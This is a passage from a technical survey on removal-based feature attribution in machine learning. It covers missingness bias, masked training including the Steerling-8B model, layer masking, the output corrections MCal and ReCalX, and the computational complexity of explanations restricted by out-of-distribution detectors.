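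Madsen and colleagues used a statistical test called MaSF to check whether texts masked according to an explanation were unfamiliar to the model. The test compares the network's activations on these texts with its activations on randomly masked validation texts, and gives a low p-value if they differ too much. Only the models trained on masked texts passed consistently. A pass is weak evidence, since the test cannot prove that inputs are familiar. The test also appears to have been wrong at least once, when it flagged completely masked texts on one dataset even though the model's accuracy on them was as expected.

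They then measured faithfulness by repeatedly masking the words an explanation ranked highest and recomputing the ranking, until every word was masked. The score is the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking. The table shows some results for SST-2. A signed method separates words that support the prediction from words that oppose it, while an absolute method ranks words by the size of their effect in either direction.

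| Explanation method | Area between the curves (%; higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Search for the most damaging order of masking | 56.4 |
| Masking one token at a time, signed | 51.6 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 |
| Masking one token at a time, absolute | 16.6 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 |

Methods that use masks performed better, as Madsen and colleagues expected, because the training made masks familiar. These methods also benefit because the test removes words in the same way they do. Signed methods have an advantage too, since they can remove all the support for one label and push the model towards the other. The experiment does not show how much the training improved the explanations, because the measure would be invalid for ordinary models.

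### Steerling-8B

In most of the work described so far, researchers started with a language model pretrained on text with few or no missing words, and removed more words only during fine-tuning. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has since trained a large language model on heavily masked text from the start. The company's own paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), describes this 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B.

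Their starting point is that ordinary training gives a model no reason to respond meaningfully to a missing input. They require a faithful explanation to meet two conditions. The first, agreement, is that its scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. If masking a word changes the output score for token $y$ by $\Delta \ell_y$, and the explanation implies a change of $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$, then

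$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$$

for some chosen tolerance $\xi$. The second condition, validity, is that the model's training included that kind of intervention. By this standard, removing words from an ordinary model fails validity. Gradients fail agreement, because they describe the effect of a tiny change and people usually want to know the effect of a large one.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. In training, MASK replaces a random share of the tokens and the model learns to restore them, so the derivation above applies with the missing token as the label. The model learns a representation of "no information at this position". When the company later trained it to follow instructions, it masked tokens in the user's messages as well as in the replies, so that prompts with missing tokens would stay in distribution.

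Madsen and colleagues score the words of a prompt using integrated gradients with MASK as the baseline. Only the two ends of the path from MASK to the actual word are states that the model was trained on, although they describe the whole path that way. A point halfway along is a blend of two word vectors, which never occurs in training. Validity therefore holds for replacing a word with MASK but not for the steps in between. The method doesn't guarantee agreement either. Integrated gradients usually moves all the words together, and completeness then guarantees only that the scores add up to the effect of masking the whole prompt. Each score may still differ from the effect of masking that one word.

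The model also has a layer that expresses each output score as a sum of contributions from "concepts", such as a topic or a tone, plus an unexplained remainder. For these contributions, agreement is exact by construction. The paper's four interpretability measures all concern this layer. After instruction training, concepts accounted for 89.3% of the size of the output scores on average, but this includes concepts that no human has named, which are the majority. None of the four measures compares a word's score with the effect of masking that word, which would be the natural test of agreement for input attributions.

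A test of the concept layer supports the general argument for training on interventions. The layer should let a user steer the model by adding a concept's vector to its internal state. After pretraining, adding these vectors lowered the quality of the text, and about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of such additions in training. When they included the additions in a later training phase, both the presence of the intended concept and the quality of the text improved.

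The table compares capability with other open models of similar size. The two columns use different sets of benchmarks.

| Model | Average before instruction training (%) | Average after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues call Steerling-8B competitive because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. However, the performance gap is considerable after instruction training, and all the comparison models date from early 2025 or before. The figures also do not isolate the effect of training with missing tokens. LLaDA, another diffusion model that learns by restoring masked text, performs about as well as LLaMA3, so masking need not reduce performance much. The company's scaling experiments found a small,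 fixed penalty from adding the concept layer, not from masking.

Too much masking did hurt performance. During pretraining, the typical share of masked tokens rose from 20% to 80%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, began to fall once the share reached about half, and was 29.8% at the end. A short run of further training with the share drawn uniformly from 0% to 100% raised the score to 41.6%, while a run with the share kept near 80% lowered it to 28.0%.

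### Whether this explains the wrong model

One objection is that retraining produces a different model from the one people wanted explained. If a bank's model refused someone's loan application last year, that person wants to know why that model refused it, and studying its replacement will not settle that. Hase and colleagues had themselves made a similar point about altered inputs.

On this view, developers should train the model on inputs with missing features before using it. Madsen and colleagues insist that people measure the same model they deploy, which rules out training a second model only for evaluation. The explanation is then about the model that makes the decisions. This works for developers who plan ahead, but not for explaining past decisions or for outsiders who cannot retrain the model.

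Even for a new model, training with missing features may change the behaviour that people want to understand, because two models with similar accuracy can use different evidence. In the bank's records, for example, salary and taxable income are always equal. An ordinary model might use only the salary, while a model trained with missing entries learns to use taxable income whenever the salary is absent. Removing either entry alone then changes nothing, so a method that removes one entry at a time gives both a score of zero, even if the decision depends heavily on income. Shapley values avoid this because their calculation also includes removing both entries together, and they give the two entries equal scores.

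An equal split is a good answer for a reader who wants to know what information the decision depends on. An auditor who wants to know which entry the model uses when both are present still needs a record in which they differ. Such a record remains out of distribution after training with missing entries, because that training adds records with gaps but none with contradictory figures.

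## How far removal distorts predictions, and whether the fault lies deep in the model

Retraining a model on incomplete inputs is worthwhile only if those inputs distort the original model's predictions. Jain and colleagues measured this distortion in two classifiers of similar size on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. The other was ViT-S, a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and turns each one into a token, as a language model does with words.

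The researchers divided each of 10,000 photographs into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They then removed more and more patches, either at random or in the order given by a saliency map, starting with the most or the least important. They painted the removed patches black for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, so that ViT-S computed its answer from the remaining patches alone.

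### What black patches do to predictions

When half the patches were removed at random, ResNet-50 assigned far too many photographs to a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while ViT-S's predictions stayed spread almost evenly over the classes.

ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly when the least important patches were removed first. Losing parts of the background should rarely change a label, so the black squares are a more likely cause than the lost information. ViT-S kept its original predictions even when large parts of the image were missing.

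When a prediction changed, Jain and colleagues checked how close the new label was to the old one in WordNet, a database that organizes words by meaning. Once a quarter of the picture was black, ResNet-50's new labels had little connection to the photograph, while ViT-S's were still related to it. In one case, ViT-S changed "flatworm" to "sea slug", a reasonable guess from what was left of the picture.

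Four other convolutional networks behaved like ResNet-50. Filling the patches with the average colour or random colours instead of black made little difference. Blurring the patches or removing much larger ones reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

The main comparison changes both the network and the way of removing patches. An appendix separates the two effects by blacking out patches for ViT-S too. With blacked-out patches, ViT-S was already much less biased than ResNet-50, and dropping tokens instead reduced the bias further. Some of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself.

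Jain and colleagues then retrained both networks with half the patches missing. ResNet-50 became much more stable, which supports the case for Counterfactual Training, while ViT-S hardly changed. They concluded that an analyst can explain an ordinary vision transformer directly, without retraining it. Consistent with this, *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) found that the effect of masking on a vision transformer's accuracy depended on what was masked, as it should. Masking more than half of a picture did not reduce accuracy if the masked patches were mostly background, but masking the same amount of foreground reduced it sharply.

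### Why a transformer can drop part of a picture

A transformer combines patches by self-attention. From each patch $j$ it computes three vectors, $q_j$, $k_j$ and $v_j$, and the new vector for patch $i$ is a weighted average over the set $P$ of patches that are present:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \in P} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{c})}{\sum_{m \in P} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{c})},$$

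where $c$ is the length of the vectors $q$ and $k$. The formula works for a set of any size. If a patch is missing, its term disappears from both sums and the remaining weights still add up to 1. The network adds each patch's position to its token before anything is dropped, so the remaining patches keep their places.

A convolutional filter cannot skip removed pixels. A 3 by 3 filter multiplies nine neighbouring values by nine fixed weights and adds the results, so it needs nine numbers at every position. Suppose a filter detects vertical edges by subtracting the left column from the right one. On an even grey area with a brightness of 0.6, its output is 0. Where a black square begins on the right, the output is $3 \times (0 - 0.6) = -1.8$, which indicates a strong edge that was not in the original photograph. Scattered black squares create a grid of such edges, which helps explain the predictions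 of crosswords and mazes.

The formula accepts fewer tokens, but its answer may not be sensible, since ordinary training always supplies all of them. In *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent vision transformers by keeping random regions that covered about a tenth of the tokens. They dropped the rest at four depths in the network, scored each patch by its effect on the prediction, and compared the rankings across depths. Seven models gave similar rankings at every depth, with average rank correlations from 0.75 to 0.91, but SigLIP 2 averaged 0.28.

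The cause was a handful of tokens with unusually large values, called sinks, in which transformers store information about the whole image. Most models have spare tokens that belong to no patch and can hold this information. SigLIP 2 has none, so its sinks form on ordinary patches, and dropping such a patch also removes information about the rest of the image. When Wyatt and colleagues protected the five tokens with the largest values, the importance that fell outside the object's bounding box shrank by up to 62%. Sinks develop partway through a network. They should matter less when an analyst drops tokens before the first layer, as Jain and colleagues did, because each token then describes only its own patch.

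### LIME with eight colours

Jain and colleagues next examined how the bias affects LIME, which fits its scores to a model's outputs on partly masked copies of an image. They made 1,000 copies of each photograph and repeated the procedure with eight fill colours, including black, white and pure red. If the colour were neutral, the lists of most important patches would be much the same every time. For ResNet-50, the lists for different colours agreed barely more than random lists would. ViT-S gave identical lists, but only because dropping tokens involves no fill colour, so the agreement doesn't show that its explanations are right.

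A top-$k$ test removes the $k$ patches that an explanation ranks highest and counts how many predictions stay the same. If the explanation is good, removing only a few patches should change many predictions. Jain and colleagues tried four explanations on each network: its own, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from the other network, and a random ranking.

On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On ViT-S, the network's own explanation worked best, followed by the explanation from the copy with a different seed, and the other two had little effect. After ResNet-50 was retrained with missing patches, its own explanation worked best too. A different method, which searches for the smallest region whose removal lowers the score, also did no better than random on the ordinary ResNet-50.

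Blacking out almost any patches changed ResNet-50's predictions, so the test could not have distinguished a good explanation from a random ranking. LIME's tie with random rankings therefore does not prove that its scores for ResNet-50 were worthless. The disagreement between colours is better evidence against the scores, because it doesn't depend on this test.

### Masking inside a convolutional network

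*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) introduces layer masking, a method that gives convolutional networks something close to token dropping. It carries a map $m$ of the missing positions through each layer of the network alongside the image.

1. Erase the values at the missing positions.
2. Fill a thin strip along the edge of each hole with the average of the neighbouring values, working inwards until the strip is as wide as the filter.
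3. Apply the layer as usual.
4. Update the map, marking an output as present if the filter touched at least one present value.

For a layer $g$ with filters of width $k$, this amounts to

$$(x, m) \;\mapsto\; \bigl(g(\text{Pad}_k(x, m)),\ \text{MaxPool}_k(m)\bigr).$$

Near the end, the network averages only over positions still marked as present. The padding removes the false edge in the example above, because the right-hand column now contains 0.6 instead of 0. The method leaves the network's weights unchanged, so it requires no retraining, but an analyst needs access to every layer.

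The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy with 16-by-16-pixel patches, averaged over masking levels from none of the image to all of it.

| How patches disappear | Random order | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

When removed patches were filled with black or grey, removing random patches harmed predictions more than removing the most important ones. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that important patches tend to lie together, whereas randomly chosen ones are scattered and form a maze-like pattern. With layer masking, removing the most important patches did more harm, as expected. Transformers still handled missing patches better.

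Layer masking also improved LIME. Greying out the 20 patches that LIME ranked highest left the model's accuracy at 0.334 when LIME had used layer masking, compared with 0.609 when it had used grey patches and 0.701 when it had used black ones. The result is more convincing because the test used grey, which should have favoured the grey version.

### The shape of the hole

The shape of a removed region can distort predictions, as can the colour that fills it. If someone cuts a pair of sunglasses out of a photograph along its outline and fills the hole with black, the result still looks like sunglasses. To isolate the effect of shape, Balasubramanian and Feizi masked objects along their outlines, then cut each mask into four pieces and moved each piece to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask covers the same amount of the image but no longer has the object's shape.

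Layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the outline mask and the highest with the rearranged one, so the shape helped the network least under this method. With black or grey masks, classes with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks, remained partly recognisable. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the network had identified the sunglasses from the face around them. The mask's colour can also make the surroundings seem less useful to the network than they are, because the network often classified a prairie grouse masked in black as a "black grouse".

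A ResNet-50 trained on pictures with random grey patches handled grey areas well but still used the outline of the grey area to recognise some classes. Random patches almost never form the outline of sunglasses, so training gives the network little chance to learn to ignore that shape.

### A number for the bias

Later researchers summarise the skew in a single number. Let $p_k$ be the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class $k$, and $p'_k$ the share after random features have been removed. The missingness bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

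$$D_{\text{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_k p'_k \ln \frac{p'_k}{p_k}.$$

It is zero if the shares stay the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose that a model labels half of all complete scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but after removal it labels 80% "healthy". Then

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.376 - 0.183 \approx 0.19 \text{ nats},$$

a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. If the model called every scan healthy, the bias would be $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A collapse from 1,000 equally common classes to one would give $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, so values from datasets with different numbers of classes are hard to compare.

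Jain and colleagues instead reported the entropy of the predictions, which measures how evenly they are spread. When the $K$ classes are equally common on complete inputs, the divergence equals $\ln K$ minus the entropy after removal, so the two measures give the same information.

The bias value does not reflect errors that cancel out. Suppose the model labels 50 scans "tumour" and 50 "healthy", and removal changes 20 predictions from "tumour" to "healthy" and another 20 from "healthy" to "tumour". The shares are still equal, so the bias is zero even though 40 predictions have changed. A low value therefore cannot show that the model handles missing features well. The tests of changed predictions and related labels detect such errors, which is a reason to report them as well.

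### Correcting only the output

Retraining, token dropping and layer masking all change how a network processes an incomplete input. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, question whether such changes are necessary. They say missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" that a small correction to the output can remove.

Their method, MCal, leaves the model frozen. A classifier's final outputs, before it converts them to probabilities, are a list $z$ of one number per class, called logits. MCal replaces them with

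$$R(z) = Wz + b,$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a list of constants. With four classes, this means fitting 20 numbers, which takes a few seconds. The fitting uses pairs of complete and incomplete inputs, and adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the corrected output for the incomplete input predicts, as well as possible, the class that the model chose for the complete one. The problem is convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which the search could get stuck. Because the bias varies with the number of missing features, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each removal rate.

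An extreme, invented example shows when correcting the output can work. Suppose a model's log odds for "tumour" are $+2$ on scans with a tumour and $-2$ on healthy ones, and black squares subtract 3 from both. The model then classifies every scan as healthy, but the two groups still have different log odds, $-1$ and $-5$, so adding 3 fixes every prediction. If black squares instead moved every scan to $-1$, no correction to the output could separate the groups again, and the fault would lie deeper in the model.

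Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on medical images with a vision transformer, on medical exam questions with the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and on tabular medical data with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The table gives the bias in thousandths of a nat, so the 80/20 example would score 193. Architectural support means attention masking for the vision transformer and Llama, and the built-in handling of missing values for XGBoost.

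| Data | Uncorrected | Retrained | Architectural support | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 118 | 0.7 | 140 | 7.4 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 170 | 26.7 | 150 | 8.8 |
| BreakHis (tissue images) | 187 | 21.9 | 154 | 4.3 |
| MedQA (text) | 161 | 170 | 26.8 | 0.9 |
| MedMCQA (text) | 189 | 152 | 140 | 9.0 |
| PhysioNet (table) | 117 | 5.6 | 81.4 | 5.0 |
| Breast Cancer (table) | 102 | 5.7 | 213 | 0.02 |
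| CTG (table of fetal heart data) | 106 | 6.6 | 285 | 3.4 |

MCal had the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was the brain scans, where retraining had about one-eleventh of MCal's bias. Retraining nearly matched MCal on PhysioNet, but it helped little or not at all on the two sets of exam questions.

Using the model's built-in support for missing values more than doubled the bias on two of the tabular datasets. At each split, XGBoost sends missing values down a default branch that it learns from gaps in the training data. If the data had few gaps, the choice of branch would have been close to arbitrary, which may explain the result. The brain scans provide stronger evidence against Jain and colleagues' conclusion that vision transformers avoid the problem without retraining. Attention masking is equivalent to dropping tokens, yet it left the transformer slightly more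 biased than black squares did, so their conclusion evidently does not hold for every transformer and dataset.

### How much the comparison proves

MCal had two advantages in this comparison. It used a different correction for each removal rate, and it was compared with a single retrained model that had trained with each feature missing half the time. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single correction for all rates typically does worse than retraining. In longer training runs on the tabular data, each method sometimes beat the other.

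Its fitting procedure also comes close to optimising the score itself. At the best value of $b$, the derivative of the loss with respect to each constant is zero, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{softmax}(Wz' + b)_k\right] = p_k,$$

where $z'$ are the logits for an incomplete input and softmax converts logits to probabilities. So on the data used for fitting, the average corrected probability of each class must match that class's share of the predictions on complete inputs. The bias score counts winning classes instead of averaging probabilities, so it can still be above zero, but a low score is to be expected even if the correction says little about individual inputs.

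Accuracy is a better test of whether the lost predictions can be recovered. MCal's accuracy matched or exceeded the uncorrected model's at every removal rate, which shows that the distorted outputs still contained some useful information.

The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP had better Sufficiency after the correction, meaning that the top-ranked patches alone preserved more of the model's confidence. But MCal is trained to restore the original prediction from fragments, so a random choice of patches might also have preserved more confidence. Removing the top-ranked patches also lowered confidence less than before. Sridhar and colleagues count this as robustness, but under the usual reading of Comprehensiveness, a smaller drop means a worse explanation. Both changes would be expected if MCal kept the output closer to the original prediction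 whichever patches were missing.

Sridhar and colleagues also did not test MCal on convolutional networks or ImageNet, the setting where Jain and colleagues had found the most severe bias. With 1,000 classes, a full matrix $W$ and its constants would contain 1,001,000 numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting when there are many classes. ResNet-50's unrelated labels suggest that black patches may destroy information in that setting as well as shift the output. It is not yet known whether a linear correction could recover as much accuracy as layer masking does.

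### Calibrated confidence

*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) also corrects the output, but focuses on confidence. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. A model that is well calibrated on complete inputs can be badly calibrated on incomplete ones.

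They prove how this affects the apparent value of a set of features $S$, measured as the fall in the model's average loss when those features are revealed and the rest stay hidden. With $f_S$ for the model's output when only $S$ is visible and $f_\emptyset$ for its output when everything is hidden,

$$v(S) = D_{\text{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset) + I(f_S, Y) - \text{CE}(f_S).$$

The middle term, the mutual information, is what the output reveals about the true label $Y$, and it is the only part that a reader would want. The last term subtracts the calibration error. The first is an error in the blank input, and it inflates the value of every set of features. If half of all patients have a tumour but the model gives a completely black scan a tumour probability of 0.2, the first term is

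$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} \approx 0.22 \text{ nats}.$$

The features appear to be worth 0.22 nats more than they are, only because the model misjudges a black picture.

A second theorem limits how far miscalibration can distort the explanation of a single prediction, but the limit is too loose to be useful. With 95% confidence, the average squared error of the scores is at most $2\,\text{CE} + \sqrt{8 \ln 20}$, where CE is the largest calibration error over all feature sets. The second term alone is about 4.9, but Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared error can never exceed 4.

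The correction, ReCalX, divides the logits by a temperature $T$. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. Ordinary temperature scaling chooses one $T$ using complete inputs, whereas ReCalX uses incomplete inputs to choose a separate $T$ for each range of removal rates. The table shows the largest calibration error across removal rates for ImageNet classifiers with pixels set to zero.

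| Model | Uncorrected | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Ordinary scaling made the vision transformer worse, so good calibration on complete pictures does not guarantee good calibration on masked ones. ReCalX also made explanations more stable when the picture changed slightly. On one dataset, the top three features in its explanations mattered more when the researchers removed them and retrained the model (the loss rose by 33%, compared with 24%). An earlier version of the work, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), reports that corrected explanations match object locations and human perception better. This makes the explanations more plausible but not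 necessarily more accurate, because a network may rely on the background.

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which one is largest, so ReCalX cannot change the predicted classes or the missingness bias defined above. In the invented tumour example, covering an empty corner with a black square lowered the model's score from 0.90 to 0.30. A high temperature can raise the 0.30 towards 0.50 but not past it, so if the original score stays at 0.90, the empty corner keeps an importance of at least 0.40. MCal's constants can raise the score past 0.50. If they add 2.84 to the log odds, the score for the covered corner rises to 0.88, and the score for the covered tumour rises from 0.15 to 0.75.

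| Region | Importance, uncorrected | With a high temperature | With 2.84 added to the log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.75 | at least 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Empty corner | 0.60 | at least 0.40 | 0.02 |

The tumour now stands out clearly from the corner, but its score of 0.15 may still be wrong. The correction assumes that a black square has the same effect wherever it lies, and nothing in the example confirms that.

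### Whether a corrected output still explains the original model

Decker and colleagues address this question with a formal condition. They call a correction information-preserving if the corrected output reveals as much about the true label as the original output did, for every set of visible features:

$$I(R(f_S(X)), Y) = I(f_S(X), Y).$$

Temperature scaling satisfies the condition, as does any correction that can be undone, including MCal's when $W$ has an inverse. But the condition is a weak guarantee, because swapping the labels "tumour" and "healthy" can also be undone and would reverse every explanation. Temperature scaling gives a stronger guarantee by preserving the model's ranking of the classes, but in doing so it leaves the skew in place.

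The argument that MCal explains the original model is different. MCal uses only the frozen model's logits and is meant to reproduce that model's own predictions, including its mistakes, instead of the true labels. The corrected scores indicate which class the original model would probably have predicted for the complete input, given its output on a fragment. Many readers of a heat map would find that closer to what they wanted to know than the raw output.

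It is still a different question from what the model computes when part of the input is black. Someone who accepts any response of the trained model as evidence will regard the 0.30 as a fact and the 0.88 as a product of the correction. A hospital could avoid the conflict by also using the corrected model for its diagnoses. If it keeps the uncorrected model and then buys a scanner that leaves black borders around its images, its doctors need to know about the drop to 0.30, which the corrected heat map would not show.

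## Which model classes can give in-distribution explanations, and at what computational cost

An analyst can also leave the model unchanged and ignore its outputs on unfamiliar inputs. This requires an OOD detector, a second model that labels each altered input as realistic or unrealistic. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) proved in *Hard to Explain* that a detector can make a simple model as computationally hard to explain as a neural network.

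### Explanations that hold for every realistic input

Amir and colleagues study explanations that are either valid or invalid, instead of importance scores. Each feature is 0 or 1, and so is the model's output. Let $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ be the input that takes the features in $S$ from the original $x$ and the rest from some other input $z$. A sufficient reason is a set $S$ that guarantees the prediction:

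$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

A contrastive reason is a set $S$ whose features can change the prediction while the others stay fixed:

$$f(x_{\bar S}; z_S) \neq f(x) \quad \text{for some } z.$$

Smaller sets are usually more informative, so the goal is to find the smallest one. A sufficient reason is more demanding than a good Sufficiency score because it must hold for every possible replacement, not just those from one replacement function. For a model that sorts handwritten zeros from ones, the possible replacements include parts of cat pictures.

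A context indicator $\pi$ is a function that excludes such cases by outputting 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for all others. A restricted sufficient reason has to preserve the prediction only on inputs where $\pi$ outputs 1, and a restricted contrastive reason has to change the prediction with such an input.

For example, let $f$ be $x_1$ AND $x_2$, and suppose the two features are equal in all real inputs.

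| Input | Output of $f$ | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | yes |
| (1, 0) | 0 | no |
| (0, 1) | 0 | no |
| (0, 0) | 0 | yes |

Without the restriction, keeping $x_1 = 1$ at the input $(1,1)$ does not guarantee the output, because $x_2$ could be 0. The smallest sufficient reason therefore contains both features, and changing either one is enough to flip the output. With the restriction, $x_1 = 1$ is sufficient by itself, because $(1,1)$ is the only realistic input with $x_1 = 1$. Flipping the output then requires changing both features, to reach $(0,0)$.

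If the sizes change, they always change in these directions, because a restriction removes possible counterexamples. At the extreme, if $\pi$ accepted only $x$ itself, the empty set would be a sufficient reason and no contrastive reason would exist. The choice of context therefore determines much of what the explanation contains.

### Three meanings of "socially aligned"

Amir and colleagues call these restricted explanations socially aligned, a term whose meaning has narrowed. Jacovi and Goldberg tied it to what readers expect, and Hase and colleagues tied it to independence from the random seed and prior. Amir and colleagues require only that a context indicator screen out unrealistic inputs, so their definition no longer refers to the reader.

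The three criteria can give different explanations. Suppose salary and taxable income are always equal in the bank's data, and the model approves a loan if the salary entry is high. An applicant has high values for both. If all records count, the high salary is the only smallest sufficient reason. If only realistic records count, the high taxable income is another, although the model never uses that entry.

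| Explanation | Jacovi and Goldberg, for an auditor asking which entry the model reads | Hase and colleagues | Amir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Salary is high", from all records | aligned | misaligned, if the seed decided which entry the model reads | misaligned |
| "Taxable income is high", from realistic records | misaligned | aligned, since every seed gives the same reasons | aligned |

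The last two columns can also differ. After Counterfactual Training, a text with missing words is familiar to the model, which meets Hase and colleagues' criterion, but a detector that accepts only natural text would still reject it. Conversely, if the detector is itself a neural network, its output on unfamiliar inputs may depend on its random seed, in which case the explanation has the same problem that Hase and colleagues wanted to remove.

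### Classes of difficulty

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the input. Four classes matter here.

| Class | What its problems have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can solve them in a number of steps that grows like a power of the size, such as $n^2$ | Does this input get the output 1? |
| NP | Checking a proposed solution is fast, but finding one may not be | Can changing at most $k$ features flip a neural network's output? |
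| $\Sigma_2^P$ | Even checking a proposed solution may require a long search for counterexamples | Do some $k$ features guarantee the network's output? |
| #P | The task is to count solutions | How many ways of filling in the missing features flip the output? |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, an assumption written P ≠ NP. With 300 features, there are $2^{300}$ possible feature sets to try, a 91-digit number.

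Amir and colleagues treat a model as interpretable if a computer can find its explanations quickly. This is a narrow sense of the word, since a computer may quickly find an explanation that no person can follow.

### Why the detector sets the cost

The comparison covers three types of model. A perceptron is a linear classifier, which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. A multi-layer perceptron is an ordinary neural network. A free binary decision diagram (FBDD) is like a decision tree, a flowchart of questions about the features, except that its branches can merge. No path through it tests the same feature twice.

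The table shows what happens when a neural network serves as the detector.

| Task | FBDD alone | FBDD with detector | Perceptron alone | Perceptron with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest contrastive reason | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Counting the completions that flip the output | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

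These results follow from three theorems. Theorem 1, the easy one, shows that restricted explanations are at least as hard to find as unrestricted ones if the class of detectors includes one that accepts everything, because the two problems are the same with that detector.

By Theorem 2, restricted explanations are also at least as hard to find as explanations of the detector. Suppose someone wants to explain a model $d$, of the same type as the detector, at the input $x$. They can build a classifier $f$ that outputs 1 for $x$ and 0 for everything else, together with a detector $\pi$ that accepts exactly those inputs on which $d$ gives a different output than it gives on $x$. Then

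$$\pi(z) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ f(z) \neq f(x) \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad d(z) \neq d(x),$$

so any method that finds restricted explanations of $f$ also explains $d$.

The proof requires a classifier class that can single out one input and a detector class that can reverse the output of any of its members. The printed theorem swaps these two conditions, but the text before it and the proof in the appendix state them correctly. The error is harmless because all three types of model meet both conditions.

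The detector in the proof rejects $x$, the input to be explained, but the same argument works for realistic inputs. Adding $x$ to the accepted inputs doesn't affect the argument, since $f$ cannot differ from its own output at $x$, and a neural network detector can easily be made to accept $x$ too.

Theorem 3 shows that if either the classifier or the detector is a neural network and the other runs quickly, restricted explanations are in the same complexity class as unrestricted explanations of a neural network. This holds because any fast yes-or-no computation can be rewritten as a neural network of reasonable size, including the combined check that the detector $\pi$ accepts an input and the classifier $f$ changes its output. The detector therefore raises the complexity class only for models that were already easier to explain than a neural network.

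### Building the detector into the model

If the classifier and the detector are of the same type, it may be possible to merge them into one model $g$ whose ordinary explanations are the restricted explanations of $f$. Amir and colleagues call a class of models self-aligned if a computer can always build such a $g$ quickly. Theorem 4 states that this works for any class that can express "and" and "if … then" between two of its members. The construction is

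$$g = \begin{cases} f \text{ OR NOT } \pi & \text{if } f(x) = 1,\\ f \text{ AND } \pi & \text{if } f(x) = 0.\end{cases}$$

In both cases $g$ gives every unrealistic input the same output as $x$, so no unrealistic input can serve as a counterexample. In the two-feature example, the $g$ built to explain $(1,1)$ is $x_1$ OR $x_2$. Fixing one feature guarantees its output, and changing that output requires flipping both features, as in the restricted explanations of $f$. But the $g$ built to explain $(0,0)$ is $x_1$ AND $x_2$. The merged model can be used to compute explanations but can't replace the classifier, because its output on unrealistic inputs depends on which prediction is being explained.

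Neural networks are self-aligned. To compute the "or" of two networks, one can place them side by side and add a final neuron that outputs 1 if either does. Changing signs in a network's last layer reverses its output, and the other logical operations can be built from "or" and this reversal.

Amir and colleagues state that FBDDs are also self-aligned, but this conflicts with *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002), which showed that no fast method can join two FBDDs with "and" into a single FBDD unless P = NP. The construction in *Hard to Explain* attaches a copy of the second diagram wherever the first ends in a 1, then deletes questions already answered on that path. This works for decision trees, where only one path leads to each node. In a diagram, many paths with different answers can meet at the same node, and each might need its own copy.

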